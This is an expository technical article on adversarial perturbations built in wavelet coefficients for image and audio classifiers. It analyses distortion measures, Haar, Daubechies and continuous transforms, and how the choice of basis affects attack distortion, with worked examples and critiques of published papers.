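# Wavelet-Domain Adversarial Perturbations for Image and Audio Classifiers

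## Adversarial perturbations, distortion measures and wavelet transforms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of a photograph or the sound pressures over the course of a recording, and returns one label from a fixed set. People often notice no difference in the changed photograph or recording, or only a faint graininess or hiss. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the changed input an adversarial example and the attack an evasion attack.

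An attacker can search for a perturbation directly in the pixels or audio samples, or in the signal's wavelet coefficients. A wavelet transform represents the signal as a sum of short waves of different lengths and positions, and the coefficients are the weights of those waves. The attacker changes some of the coefficients, then inverts the transform to get back an image or sound. Some papers that use this second method report smaller perturbations. How to interpret those results depends on how perturbation size is measured and how the transform affects that measurement.

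### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the original input, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $C$ for the classifier. The attacker wants the smallest $\delta$ for which $C(x+\delta)$ is a wrong label, with $x+\delta$ still a valid input (pixel values between 0 and 1, say, or audio samples within the 16-bit range). In this form the problem is hard to solve. The label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so it gives the search no hint of whether a step went the right way. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, trace the usual way out to Szegedy and colleagues, who first noticed adversarial examples in image classification. The attacker drops the condition on the label, puts in its place a loss $\ell$ that falls as the model gets closer to the error, and minimises a sum such as

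$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta).$$

The first term is the distortion, and the constant $c$ sets how much distortion the attacker accepts to get closer to the error. The attacker doesn't know the right $c$ in advance, so they try several values, for instance by bisection, and keep the smallest perturbation that causes the error.

Carlini and Wagner also designed a loss that many later attacks borrow, among them the wavelet attack of Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*. In the form that appears in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it is

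$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $Z_i$ is the logit of label $i$, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. Suppose an image scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". The loss is 1.8. It reaches zero when the two scores tie and goes negative once "dog" leads, down to a floor of $-\kappa$. Past that floor, a wider lead does not lower the loss, so the search does not add distortion to gain more confidence. With $\kappa = 0$, the perturbed image lies at the border between the two labels, and almost any further change can switch it back. A larger $\kappa$ makes the error more robust but requires a larger perturbation, so the perturbation sizes of attacks with different $\kappa$ are not directly comparable.

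Some attacks put a hard limit on the size of $\delta$ instead of penalizing it. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version with both a limit on the largest change to any one input value and an optional penalty that favours, for example, perturbations with few non-zero entries. Under a hard limit, the attacker uses as much distortion as the limit allows, and the more informative result is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs, all classified correctly beforehand, that end in the error the attacker sought. Under a penalty, the success rate is often near 100%, so the average distortion is more informative. An attack with a higher success rate than another is not clearly better if it also uses more distortion.

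The loss above is for a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and its loss compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the other labels. Carlini and Wagner treat untargeted attacks as strictly weaker and leave them aside. Among targeted attacks, the choice of target matters a lot, so they report three variants, in which the target is a random wrong label, the easiest one to reach, or the hardest. Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an untargeted error in speech transcription, such as "sentense" for "sentence", is usually useless to an attacker. But if a model recognises only a handful of voice commands, turning "stop" into anything else may be enough.

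The attacker's knowledge of the model makes at least as much difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest white-box attacks, takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction the gradient indicates. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST describes the typical situation as query access: the attacker submits inputs to a model, perhaps one hosted by a cloud company, and gets back labels or confidence scores. Each input evaluated counts as one query. Queries take time and may cost money, so the attacker has reason to limit their number as well as the distortion.

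An attacker without access to the target's gradient can instead compute a perturbation on a substitute model, to which they have full access, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Santamaria-Pang, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations*, call their attack of this type "black-box", although it sends no queries to the target while building the perturbation. The same term also covers attacks that need two thousand queries per image, so it obscures a large difference in the resources required.

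### Measuring distortion

Three of the usual measures are norms, or close relatives of norms, of the vector $\delta = (\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$. $L_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}$. $L_\infty$ is the size of the largest single entry, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. They can disagree about which of two perturbations is smaller. Take a grey image with pixel values from 0 to 1, and compare a change of 0.5 to a single pixel with a change of 0.1 to each of 100 pixels:

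| Measure | One pixel, by 0.5 | 100 pixels, by 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 1 | 100 |
| $L_2$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first perturbation is half the size of the second under $L_2$ but five times as large under $L_\infty$. Neither measure shows which one a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

The way distortion is calculated also complicates comparisons. Carlini and Wagner describe $L_2$ as a "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula sums the squared differences instead of averaging them, so $L_2$ grows with the size of the image. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 gives an $L_2$ distance of 0.28 on a 28 × 28 greyscale digit image and 5.2 on a 299 × 299 colour photograph. $L_2$ figures are therefore comparable only between images with the same dimensions and pixel scale. To compare $L_0$ figures,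 one has to know whether a colour pixel counts once or three times (Carlini and Wagner count it once).

For sound, the common measure is relative loudness in decibels. Carlini and Wagner's audio paper defines it through peaks:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| \;-\; 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|.$$

This is $L_\infty$ again, measured relative to the signal on a logarithmic scale. A perturbation whose peak is a tenth of the signal's peak has a level of −20 dB, one with half the peak is at about −6 dB, and one with an equal peak is at 0 dB. Lower values mean quieter perturbations. Cai and colleagues print the formula with its two terms swapped, which would give perturbations quieter than the signal positive values, but the values they report follow the convention above.

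The similarly named *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), which concerns attacks with vocal masks, calculates decibels by comparing sound intensities rather than peaks, and the two definitions can give very different values. For a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, all of magnitude 1, a steady hiss of magnitude 0.1 measures −20 dB under both definitions. A single-sample click of magnitude 0.1 also measures −20 dB by peaks, but about −62 dB by intensity, if intensity means the average squared value, because the average spreads the click's energy over the whole second.

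The distortion measure reported in a results table may also differ from the one the attacker minimised. Carlini and Wagner found that minimising the peak directly tends to make the search oscillate without settling, so their audio attack minimises $L_2$ under a limit on relative loudness and lowers that limit step by step until no solution remains.

### The Haar transform

The simplest wavelet transform, which Alfréd Haar proposed in 1909, needs only sums and differences. Take two neighbouring samples $a$ and $b$ and replace them with

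$$s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The number $s$ is proportional to the pair's average, and $d$ is proportional to the difference between its members. We can recover the pair exactly from $a = (s+d)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (s-d)/\sqrt2$. The factor $\sqrt2$ ensures that $s^2+d^2 = a^2+b^2$.

A full transform applies this step to every pair, stores the differences, and repeats the procedure on the sums until only one sum remains. For the signal (4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9), each pair in the first round has equal members, so the four differences are zero and the sums are 5.66, 5.66, 12.73 and 12.73. The second round pairs those sums and gives two more zero differences and new sums of 8 and 18. In the last round the sum is $26/\sqrt2 \approx 18.38$ and the difference is $-10/\sqrt2 \approx -7.07$. The transform thus turns the eight samples into eight coefficients, six of which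 are zero.

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared entries, or its squared $L_2$ norm. The energy is $4\cdot16 + 4\cdot81 = 388$ for the samples and $338 + 50 = 388$ for the coefficients. The two are equal for any signal because the Haar transform is orthonormal, so it rotates the coordinate axes (possibly with a reflection) and preserves all lengths and angles.

Each coefficient is the weight of one short wave. The coefficient −7.07 is the weight of the wave $(1,1,1,1,-1,-1,-1,-1)/\sqrt8$, and 18.38 is the weight of a flat line at height $1/\sqrt8$. Multiplying each by its weight and adding the results gives the original signal.

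The example is a favourable case because the jump falls exactly in the middle. If the jump moves one sample to the right, giving (4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9), the transform has four non-zero coefficients: 16.62, −5.30, −2.50 and −3.54. Still, a single jump in an otherwise flat signal produces at most one non-zero difference per round. A signal of 1,024 samples goes through ten rounds, so at most 11 of its 1,024 coefficients are non-zero, wherever the jump lies.

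A signal is sparse if few of its coefficients are non-zero. Real recordings are almost never sparse, but they can be compressible, with nearly all of their energy in a few coefficients. The ramp (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8) is compressible but not sparse under the Haar transform. *Discrete Wavelet Transform (DWT)*, a documentation page for the Python library PyWavelets, lists the first two rounds of the ramp's Haar transform: four differences of −0.71, two of −2, and sums of 5 and 13. A third round turns the sums into 12.73 and −5.66. None of the eight final coefficients is zero, yet the largest two hold 194 of the 204 units of energy, or 95%.

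### Images, longer filters and borders

For an image, the discrete wavelet transform (DWT) runs the same step along every row and then along every column of the result. Each 2 × 2 block of pixels becomes four numbers. The first is half the sum of all four pixels. The other three are half the differences found by subtracting the sum of the bottom row from that of the top row, the right column from the left column, and one diagonal from the other. A block with two 9s above two 4s, a small piece of horizontal edge, gives 13 for the first number, 5 for the second and zero for the other two.

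Numbers of the same kind from all blocks form a subband. LL (low-low, sums in both directions) is a half-size version of the picture, and Santamaria-Pang and colleagues call its values the approximation coefficients. The other three subbands hold detail. HH has the diagonal differences, while LH and HL have the horizontal and vertical ones, though conventions differ on which is which. The next level splits LL in the same way and leaves the detail subbands unchanged. Three levels make ten subbands, and in a 256 × 256 picture the final LL is a 32 × 32 thumbnail with one sixty-fourth of all the coefficients.

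Haar detail coefficients are zero on flat stretches but not on slopes. On the ramp above, all the finest differences were −0.71, even though the ramp has no abrupt changes. Ingrid Daubechies constructed a family of longer filters that take weighted sums over more samples, with weights chosen so that smooth stretches yield no detail. The filter db$N$ has $2N$ weights, and its detail coefficients vanish wherever the signal follows a polynomial of degree below $N$. So db1 is Haar, and db2, with four weights, also gives zero on straight slopes. But an edge disturbs more coefficients per level when the filter is longer, because more filter positions overlap it. Among published attacks, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues use the short db2 filter, and Cai and colleagues use the much longer db45, which has 90 weights.

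A filter of 90 weights also extends past the edge of the image, so the transform needs values for the samples beyond it. PyWavelets' *Signal extension modes* lists the common choices, which include zeros, copies of the last value, a mirror image of the signal, the signal wrapped round to its other end, and a straight line that continues the last slope. Most of these produce more coefficients than there were samples, and the excess grows with the length of the filter. A side of $n$ samples and a filter of $F$ weights give $\lfloor (n+F-1)/2 \rfloor$ sums and as many differences. The classifier that Cai and colleagues attack takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. With db45 and mirrored borders, the side of a subband is 194 after one level, 141 after two and 115 after three. This gives 676,353 coefficients across the three colours, which matches the figure in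 their paper. They describe this as "slightly larger" than the pixel dimension, but it is two and a half times as large. PyWavelets' periodization mode, a variant of wrapping, would have kept the count at 270,453.

The surplus can also make the $L_2$ norm of the coefficients differ from that of the samples. MathWorks' *Border Effects*, a page in the MATLAB manual, demonstrates this with a three-level db4 transform of a test signal. With 1,024 samples and periodized borders, samples and coefficients have the same energy up to rounding. With two extra samples at the front, the energies differ by 1.40. With the original 1,024 samples and straight-line extension, they differ by 113.58. The inverse transform recovers the signal in every case, but only the first transform is orthonormal. For an orthogonal wavelet and $J$ levels, the page guarantees orthonormality only for periodized borders and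 a signal length divisible by $2^J$. Because 299 is odd, no border rule on that page is guaranteed to make the transform of a 299-pixel image orthonormal. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem in their results by measuring $L_2$ on the pixels.

Their formulation of the attack moves the search into the new coordinates:

$$\min_{\delta}\; f\big(\mathrm{IWT}(\mathrm{WT}(x)+\delta)\big) + \lambda\|\delta\|_0.$$

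WT is the wavelet transform, IWT is its inverse, and $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss. The attacker transforms the input $x$, adds $\delta$ to the coefficients, and transforms back. The classifier receives only the resulting image or audio. Because the transforms are linear and the inverse recovers $x$ exactly, the change to the classifier's input is $\mathrm{IWT}(\delta)$. The penalty is the number of altered coefficients. Changing one coefficient can slightly change thousands of pixels, so a perturbation with a small $L_0$ in the coefficients can have a very large $L_0$ in the image.

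### The continuous transform

The DWT uses few coefficients because its scales double from level to level and it places longer waves at fewer positions. This makes its frequency resolution rather coarse for sound. In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, the finest detail level covers roughly 4,000 to 8,000 hertz, the next covers 2,000 to 4,000, and so on down by octaves, so two speech sounds that differ within one octave end up in the same subband.

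The continuous wavelet transform (CWT) places the wave at every sample and stretches it to many closely spaced lengths. Cai and colleagues use 111 lengths for one-second clips of 16,000 samples, which gives 1,776,000 coefficients. For oscillating signals, they prefer the CWT with analytic wavelets, which are complex-valued waves that separate the strength of an oscillation from its phase.

The CWT is redundant. It produces more coefficients than the 16,000 numbers that fully determine the sound, and neighbouring waves overlap so much that each coefficient largely repeats the information in those around it. Mathematicians call such families of functions frames. MathWorks notes that the members of a frame are usually not linearly independent, so a signal can have many different expansions in them. If an attacker changes one CWT coefficient and inverts the transform, the result is a short burst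 of sound whose own CWT has many non-zero coefficients. Different changes to the coefficients can produce the same sound. The $L_2$ size of a change to the coefficients also no longer equals its $L_2$ size in the recording, even if border effects are ignored.

### Why pictures and sounds compress

Most of a photograph consists of regions where brightness changes slowly, such as sky, skin or a wall, separated by comparatively thin edges. In the slow regions the differences are close to zero at every scale, and only the coefficients near edges are large. These regions and edges are two-dimensional versions of the ramp and the step above. The JPEG 2000 image format relies on this pattern. It stores wavelet coefficients, and an encoder can round the small ones to zero with little visible loss. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues likewise state that fine detail accounts for only a small fraction of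 an image's energy. When Cai and colleagues kept only coefficients above 0.05 in magnitude for their test photographs, the number of variables fell by 67.3% on average, to about 90,000. (This remainder fits a starting point of 268,203, not 676,353, so the percentage seems to refer to the number of pixel values.) However, this is only a rough count of coefficients and doesn't measure how much energy the small ones held.

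The case for using wavelets on sound is more mixed. A click or the onset of a consonant is short, so a short wavelet suits it. But a sustained vowel or a held note is a steady oscillation, which a DWT with short filters spreads over many coefficients. The common music formats MP3 and AAC use a variant of the discrete cosine transform instead.

That transform, the DCT, is also the main alternative to wavelets for images, and the older JPEG format applies it to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Like Haar, it is orthonormal in its usual scaling, but its basis functions are cosines that span the whole block or signal, so each coefficient has a precise frequency but no position. The step (4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9) has two nonzero Haar coefficients but five nonzero DCT coefficients: 18.38, −6.41, 2.25, −1.50 and 1.27. By contrast, a single sampled cosine from the DCT's own set has one nonzero coefficient in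 the DCT and several in Haar. Neither basis is more compact for every signal, and neither was designed for perturbations, which need not resemble the images or sounds they are added to.

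## What a change of basis can and cannot do to distortion

An orthonormal wavelet transform cannot lower the smallest $L_2$ distortion that fools a classifier. To see why, write the transform as a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = I$. A pixel perturbation $\delta$ then has the coefficients $u = W\delta$, and $W^\top u$ gives $\delta$ back. Take any $\delta$ that causes the error the attacker wants. Its coefficients describe the same perturbed image, so they cause the same error, and

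$$\|u\|_2^2 = \delta^\top W^\top W\,\delta = \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Every successful perturbation in one domain has a counterpart of equal size in the other, so the minimum distortion is the same in both. This holds for any classifier and for both targeted and untargeted attacks. If the attacker measures distortion on the pixels, any transform whose inverse can produce every image leaves the minimum unchanged, even if the transform isn't orthonormal.

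Attackers rarely reach the true minimum, though, so the path of the search matters too. Let $f$ be the function the attacker minimises. In terms of the coefficients $c = Wx$, the function is $f(W^\top c)$, and by the chain rule its gradient is $W\nabla f(x)$, the transform of the pixel gradient. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, derive the same rule for the cosine transform. One step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is then

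$$c_{t+1} = c_t - \eta\, W\nabla f(x_t), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad x_{t+1} = W^\top c_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla f(x_t).$$

The right-hand equation is the ordinary pixel step, so a pixel search and a coefficient search that start from the same image produce identical images at every step.

Optimisation researchers call this property rotation equivariance. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives a short proof for stochastic gradient descent, and *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) includes gradient descent with momentum. Both papers are about training networks, where the coordinates are weights instead of pixels, but the algebra is the same. In a numerical check in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotated and unrotated runs of gradient descent differed only by rounding error (a relative error below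 $10^{-15}$).

In related work on attacks against neural image compressors, *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) states that adding noise to wavelet coefficients is "functionally equivalent" to adding noise to pixels, because the transform is linear. It concludes that additive noise does not use the wavelet transform's separation of scales and directions. It instead replaces each coefficient $w$ with $\mathrm{sign}(w)\log(e^{|w|}+n)$, which for the same small noise value $n$ changes a large coefficient less than a small one.

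The remark is correct about which images an attacker can reach, but its conclusion is a bit too strong. An attacker who allows more additive noise in fine subbands than in coarse ones already uses the separation. The nonlinear rule also doesn't reach any new images, because subtracting the original image from the result gives an ordinary perturbation $\delta$ that a pixel attack could have added. The rule only changes which perturbations fit within a given limit on $n$.

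### Theorem 1 of Santamaria-Pang and colleagues

Santamaria-Pang and colleagues use a theorem to support their wavelet attack, which changes only the detail coefficients and keeps the original image's approximation coefficients. They start from an attacker who maximises the classifier's loss over all images $X'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $X$. According to Theorem 1, we can rewrite this problem as maximising the loss over detail coefficients $d'$ within some distance $\tilde\epsilon$ of the original details $d$. The proof sets out to show that a suitable $\tilde\epsilon$ exists whenever $\|X'-X\| < \epsilon$.

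With an orthonormal transform and the $L_2$ norm, this takes one line. The approximation coefficients of $X$ and $X'$ are equal, so they cancel, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|X'-X\|_2^2 = \sum_{j,k}\big(d'_{jk}-d_{jk}\big)^2.$$

So $\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon$ works, provided the distance covers the details at all scales together.

The published proof differs from the one-line argument and contains two errors. First, it bounds the change in the image by a sum of coefficient changes, then bounds that sum by its largest term, but a sum of positive numbers is larger than its largest term. If two detail coefficients change by 1 each, the image changes by $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, while the largest coefficient change is only 1. Second, an upper bound on the image change shows that small coefficient changes make small image changes, but the proof had to show the converse. These errors don't matter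 much because the one-line argument fixes both.

The more serious limitation is the assumption that $X$ and $X'$ share their approximation coefficients. The attacker's original problem has no such condition. Adding it shrinks the set of allowed images, so the highest achievable loss can fall but not rise, and the smaller set may not contain any image that fools the classifier. For example, if a classifier uses only the average brightness of each 2 × 2 block, an attack on the finest Haar details can never change the label, because changing those details does not affect the averages.

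Santamaria-Pang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that attackers could aim at an optimal resolution and that the result makes no assumption about the type of attack. The second conclusion is right, since the loss can be any function. But the proof doesn't compare scales with each other, or wavelets with pixels, so it gives no reason to expect that some resolutions are better than others. The evidence for the wavelet attack therefore has to come from their experiments.

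### Using only some of the coefficients

The equivalence holds for an attacker who measures distortion in $L_2$, can change every coefficient by any amount, and follows the plain gradient. Many attacks differ from this by limiting the number of changed coefficients, leaving some subbands unchanged, stepping by the sign of the gradient, capping the largest change, clipping values to a valid range, or using a redundant transform. In any of these cases, the choice of basis can increase or decrease the distortion.

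We can calculate the cost of leaving coefficients out exactly for a linear classifier. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score leads the rival's, and let $w$ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixels. Adding $\delta$ changes the lead by $w\cdot\delta$, so the attacker needs $w\cdot\delta = -m$. Since $|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, the smallest perturbation has

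$$\|\delta^*\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2},$$

and it points directly against the gradient.

In wavelet coordinates the gradient is $v = Ww$, which has the same length. Suppose the attacker may change only the coefficients in some set $K$. The other entries of $v$ then have no effect, and the smallest perturbation has size $m/\|v_K\|_2$. If $p = \|v_K\|_2^2/\|v\|_2^2$ is the share of the gradient's energy that the set $K$ holds, then

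$$\|\delta_K^*\|_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\cdot\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give an equivalent formula for any subspace. The factors below come from simple arithmetic, not from an experiment:

| Share of gradient energy in the allowed coefficients | Smallest $L_2$ distortion, relative to the full search |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.005 |
| 90% | 1.05 |
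| 50% | 1.41 |
| 20% | 2.24 |
| 1/64 | 8 |

The share is never above 1, so restricting the perturbation cannot lower the minimum distortion. This limit holds for any classifier and any distortion measure, because the restricted perturbations are a subset of all perturbations. If a restricted attack produces less distortion than an unrestricted one under the same conditions, the unrestricted search stopped before reaching its minimum.

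The restriction adds little distortion, however, in a basis where the gradient is compressible. In an invented example, the gradient is the earlier step signal (4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9), whose two non-zero Haar coefficients are 18.38 and −7.07. An attacker who may change only one Haar coefficient chooses the larger, which holds 338 of the 388 units of energy, or 87%, and the distortion rises by a factor of 1.07. An attacker who may change only one sample gets 81 units, or 21%, and the factor is 2.19. With two changes allowed, the factor is 1 in the Haar basis and 1.55 in the samples. Under an $L_0$ limit, the attacker therefore does better in the Haar basis here. But if the gradient were a single spike, one sample would hold all of its energy and the best Haar coefficient only half.

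So the attacker needs a compressible gradient, which a compressible image doesn't guarantee. Cai and colleagues argue that wavelet transforms extract the important features of the data, so they expect the loss to have even sparser gradients in wavelet coefficients than in pixels, but they don't measure this.

Deep networks aren't linear, but the formula can still be a good approximation near a given image. Fawzi and colleagues tested this with random subspaces. A random subspace with $m$ of $d$ dimensions (here $m$ is not the margin) holds about $m/d$ of the energy of any fixed gradient, so the distortion should grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. For each of four image classifiers, they searched for the smallest adversarial perturbations and averaged their sizes over 1,000 images. When $m/d$ was 1/100, the formula predicted a factor of 10, and the measured averages were only 4% to 10%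 higher. They take the close fit as a sign that the networks' decision boundaries curve very little near the images.

A well-chosen basis should need much less distortion than a random subspace, and low-frequency cosines do. Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on images with 150,528 pixel values, then repeated it with only the 2,352 lowest-frequency cosine coefficients, or one in 64. Both versions succeeded on every image. The average squared error per pixel value rose from $2.78\times10^{-5}$ to $6.94\times10^{-5}$, a factor of 2.5, or roughly 1.58 in $L_2$ distortion. A random subspace of that size would increase $L_2$ distortion by a factor of about 8. If the network were linear, a factor of 1.58 would mean that these coefficients held about 40% of the gradient's energy. This estimate is rough because it compares averages over many images.

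Guo and colleagues call the restricted perturbations "near-optimal", which somewhat overstates the result, since the restriction increases $L_2$ distortion by 58%. Tighter restrictions increase the distortion further and make the attack fail more often. With 588 coefficients, the distortion increases by a factor of about 2.4 and the attack fails on 4.5% of images. With 147 coefficients, it fails on 44%.

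Which coefficients hold the gradient's energy depends on the classifier and its training data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2020) measured the $L_2$ distance from test images to the decision boundary in separate bands of cosine frequencies. For networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs), the distance was much shorter at low frequencies than at high ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images, the distances were more even. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found no differences between directions when they used a random orthonormal basis instead of cosines.

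They also trained new networks on images with the low and high frequencies swapped. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, so the pattern doesn't come from the architecture alone. A basis that suits an attack on one classifier could therefore be a poor choice for another, even if both have the same architecture.

A restriction can still help an attacker whose search is too short to find the minimum. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared an iterative gradient attack with and without a restriction to low cosine frequencies, under the same $L_\infty$ limit. On an ordinary network, the restriction lowered the success rate. On a network trained on adversarial examples, it raised the success rate of one-step untargeted attacks and ten-step targeted attacks, but did not help ten-step untargeted attacks.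 Sharma and colleagues explain that once the unrestricted attack succeeds consistently, a restriction "only limits the attack". Attackers who have to estimate the gradient from queries are usually far from consistent success, which is one reason restrictions are more attractive to them.

### Sign steps

The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by the same amount $g$, so its result depends on the choice of coordinates. A small calculation, not taken from any of the papers, shows how, using the four Haar coefficients of one 2 × 2 block. The diagonal difference is the diagonal through the top-left pixel minus the other diagonal. In the inverse transform, the top-left pixel is half the sum of the four coefficients, and each of the other pixels is half the sum after the signs of two of the differences are flipped.

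A sign step moves each coefficient by $+g$ or $-g$. The $L_2$ size of the change is $\sqrt{4g^2} = 2g$ in the coefficients, and therefore also in the pixels. If all four coefficients rise by $g$, the top-left pixel rises by $2g$ and the other three stay the same. If the diagonal coefficient falls by $g$ while the other three coefficients rise by $g$, three pixels rise by $g$ and the bottom-right one falls by $g$. In eight of the sixteen sign patterns, one pixel moves by $2g$, and in the other eight, all four pixels move by $g$. A sign step taken directly in the pixels moves all four by $g$ if no entry of the gradient is zero.

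The basis also affects how much the step achieves. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) gives a proof that a sign step makes the most progress possible under a limit on the largest coordinate change, and that this progress equals the step size times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, its $L_1$ norm. That sum is different in different bases. Consider two invented gradients, with the pixels in the order top-left, top-right, bottom-left, bottom-right. All the steps in this table have an $L_2$ size of $2g$:

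| Pixel gradient | Haar gradient | Progress, pixel sign step | Progress, Haar sign step | Progress, step along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 2, 2) | 8$g$ | 10$g$ | 10.6$g$ |
| (5, 3, 3, 3) | (7, 1, 1, 1) | 14$g$ | 10$g$ | 14.4$g$ |

The sign step makes more progress in whichever domain has the gradient spread more evenly across its entries, whereas sparse attacks do best where a few entries dominate. A wavelet basis that makes the gradient compressible therefore helps an attacker who changes few coefficients but, at equal $L_2$, hurts one who takes sign steps in all of them. The sign step does not beat the plain gradient in either row.

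Adam, an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient, depends on the basis in a similar way. Its first step points in the same direction as a sign step. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that reordering the coordinates doesn't affect Adam but that a general rotation does. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* reports an experiment that fitted a matrix to measurements. Rotating the coordinates changed the parameters Adam learned by up to 91% within 40 steps, and the fitted matrix by about a third of its size. Reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs changed nothing beyond rounding error.

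A Haar transform mixes neighbouring pixels rather than just reordering them, so Adam will generally take a different path through Haar coefficients than through pixels. Whether that path is better depends on the loss. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) relates the performance of sign steps to how closely the main directions of the loss's curvature line up with the coordinate axes. A comparison of pixel and wavelet attacks that both use Adam therefore measures the interaction of basis and optimiser, even if the code is otherwise identical.

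### Peaks

An $L_\infty$ limit also depends on the basis. In pixel coordinates, the allowed perturbations form a cube aligned with the axes. Limiting the largest coefficient change also gives a cube, but a rotated one that contains different perturbations. If an attacker changes each Haar coefficient of an image by at most $\epsilon$, a pixel can still change by up to $2\epsilon$ with one level of the transform, as the sign-step example shows. With three levels, it can change by up to $2.75\epsilon$, since each pixel receives contributions from ten coefficients. A coefficient limit of 0.03 is therefore a different constraint from a pixel limit of 0.03.

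The peak of a perturbation also depends on how widely its energy spreads. A perturbation with energy $E$ on a single sample has a peak of $\sqrt E$. Spread evenly over $n$ samples, the same energy gives each of them $\sqrt{E/n}$, so the peak falls by a factor of $\sqrt n$ while $L_2$ stays the same. On the peak-based decibel scale for audio, this is a reduction of $10\log_{10} n$ dB:

| Samples sharing the energy | Peak divided by | Reduction in peak level |
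|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 dB |
| 1,024 | 32 | 30 dB |
| 16,000 | 126 | 42 dB |

Changing one wavelet coefficient produces this kind of spreading automatically. A third-level Haar coefficient of an image covers 64 pixels, so a change of 0.8 in the coefficient moves each pixel by 0.1. Cai and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method because the inverse transform spreads the energy of a sparse perturbation, and the result seems more natural than a sparse change to the pixels.

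However, a pixel attack can also spread its energy. For a linear classifier, the smallest possible peak is $m/\|w\|_1$, where $m$ is again the margin. A sign step of the right size in the pixels achieves this peak, so no wavelet attack can have a lower one. The wavelet attack's advantage is over pixel attacks that concentrate their changes on a few samples, and it appears when perturbations are compared by peak loudness, even if they have the same energy.

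### Clipping

An attacker usually keeps pixel values in the valid range by clipping them. For instance, *WaveTransform* (Anshumaan et al., 2020) changes chosen subbands, inverts the transform and then clips the pixels. If the transform is orthonormal and all coefficients are free, the pixel and coefficient searches remain equivalent when pixels are clipped after each step, because both apply the same clipping to the same image. Clipping the coefficients to their own range breaks this equivalence, because a box around the coefficients defines a different set of images from a box around the pixels.

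Pixel clipping can also spread a change in one subband to others. Suppose a white block has all four pixels at 1, and an attacker raises only its diagonal Haar coefficient by 0.2. The pixels on one diagonal become 1.1 and those on the other 0.9. Clipping returns the 1.1s to 1, which leaves the diagonal coefficient raised by only 0.1 and lowers the LL coefficient by 0.1. An attack on the HH subband can therefore alter other subbands in very bright or dark regions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoided this problem by not enforcing the pixel range, since they wanted to measure distances to the decision boundary, not to produce plausible images.

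### Redundant transforms

Because a redundant transform has many sets of coefficients for the same signal, a penalty on the coefficients can mislead the attacker about the distortion in the signal. In a toy transform with two samples and three coefficients, let the first sample be $c_1 + c_2$ and the second be $c_3$. An attacker can raise the first sample by 1 by changing $c_1$ and $c_2$ by (0.5, 0.5), which has an $L_2$ size of 0.71, or by (10, −9), which has a size of 13.5. Raising the second sample by 1 requires changing $c_3$ by 1, which has a size of 1. An attacker who penalises the size of the coefficient changes can therefore raise the first sample with a smaller penalty than the second, although both changes distort the signal equally.

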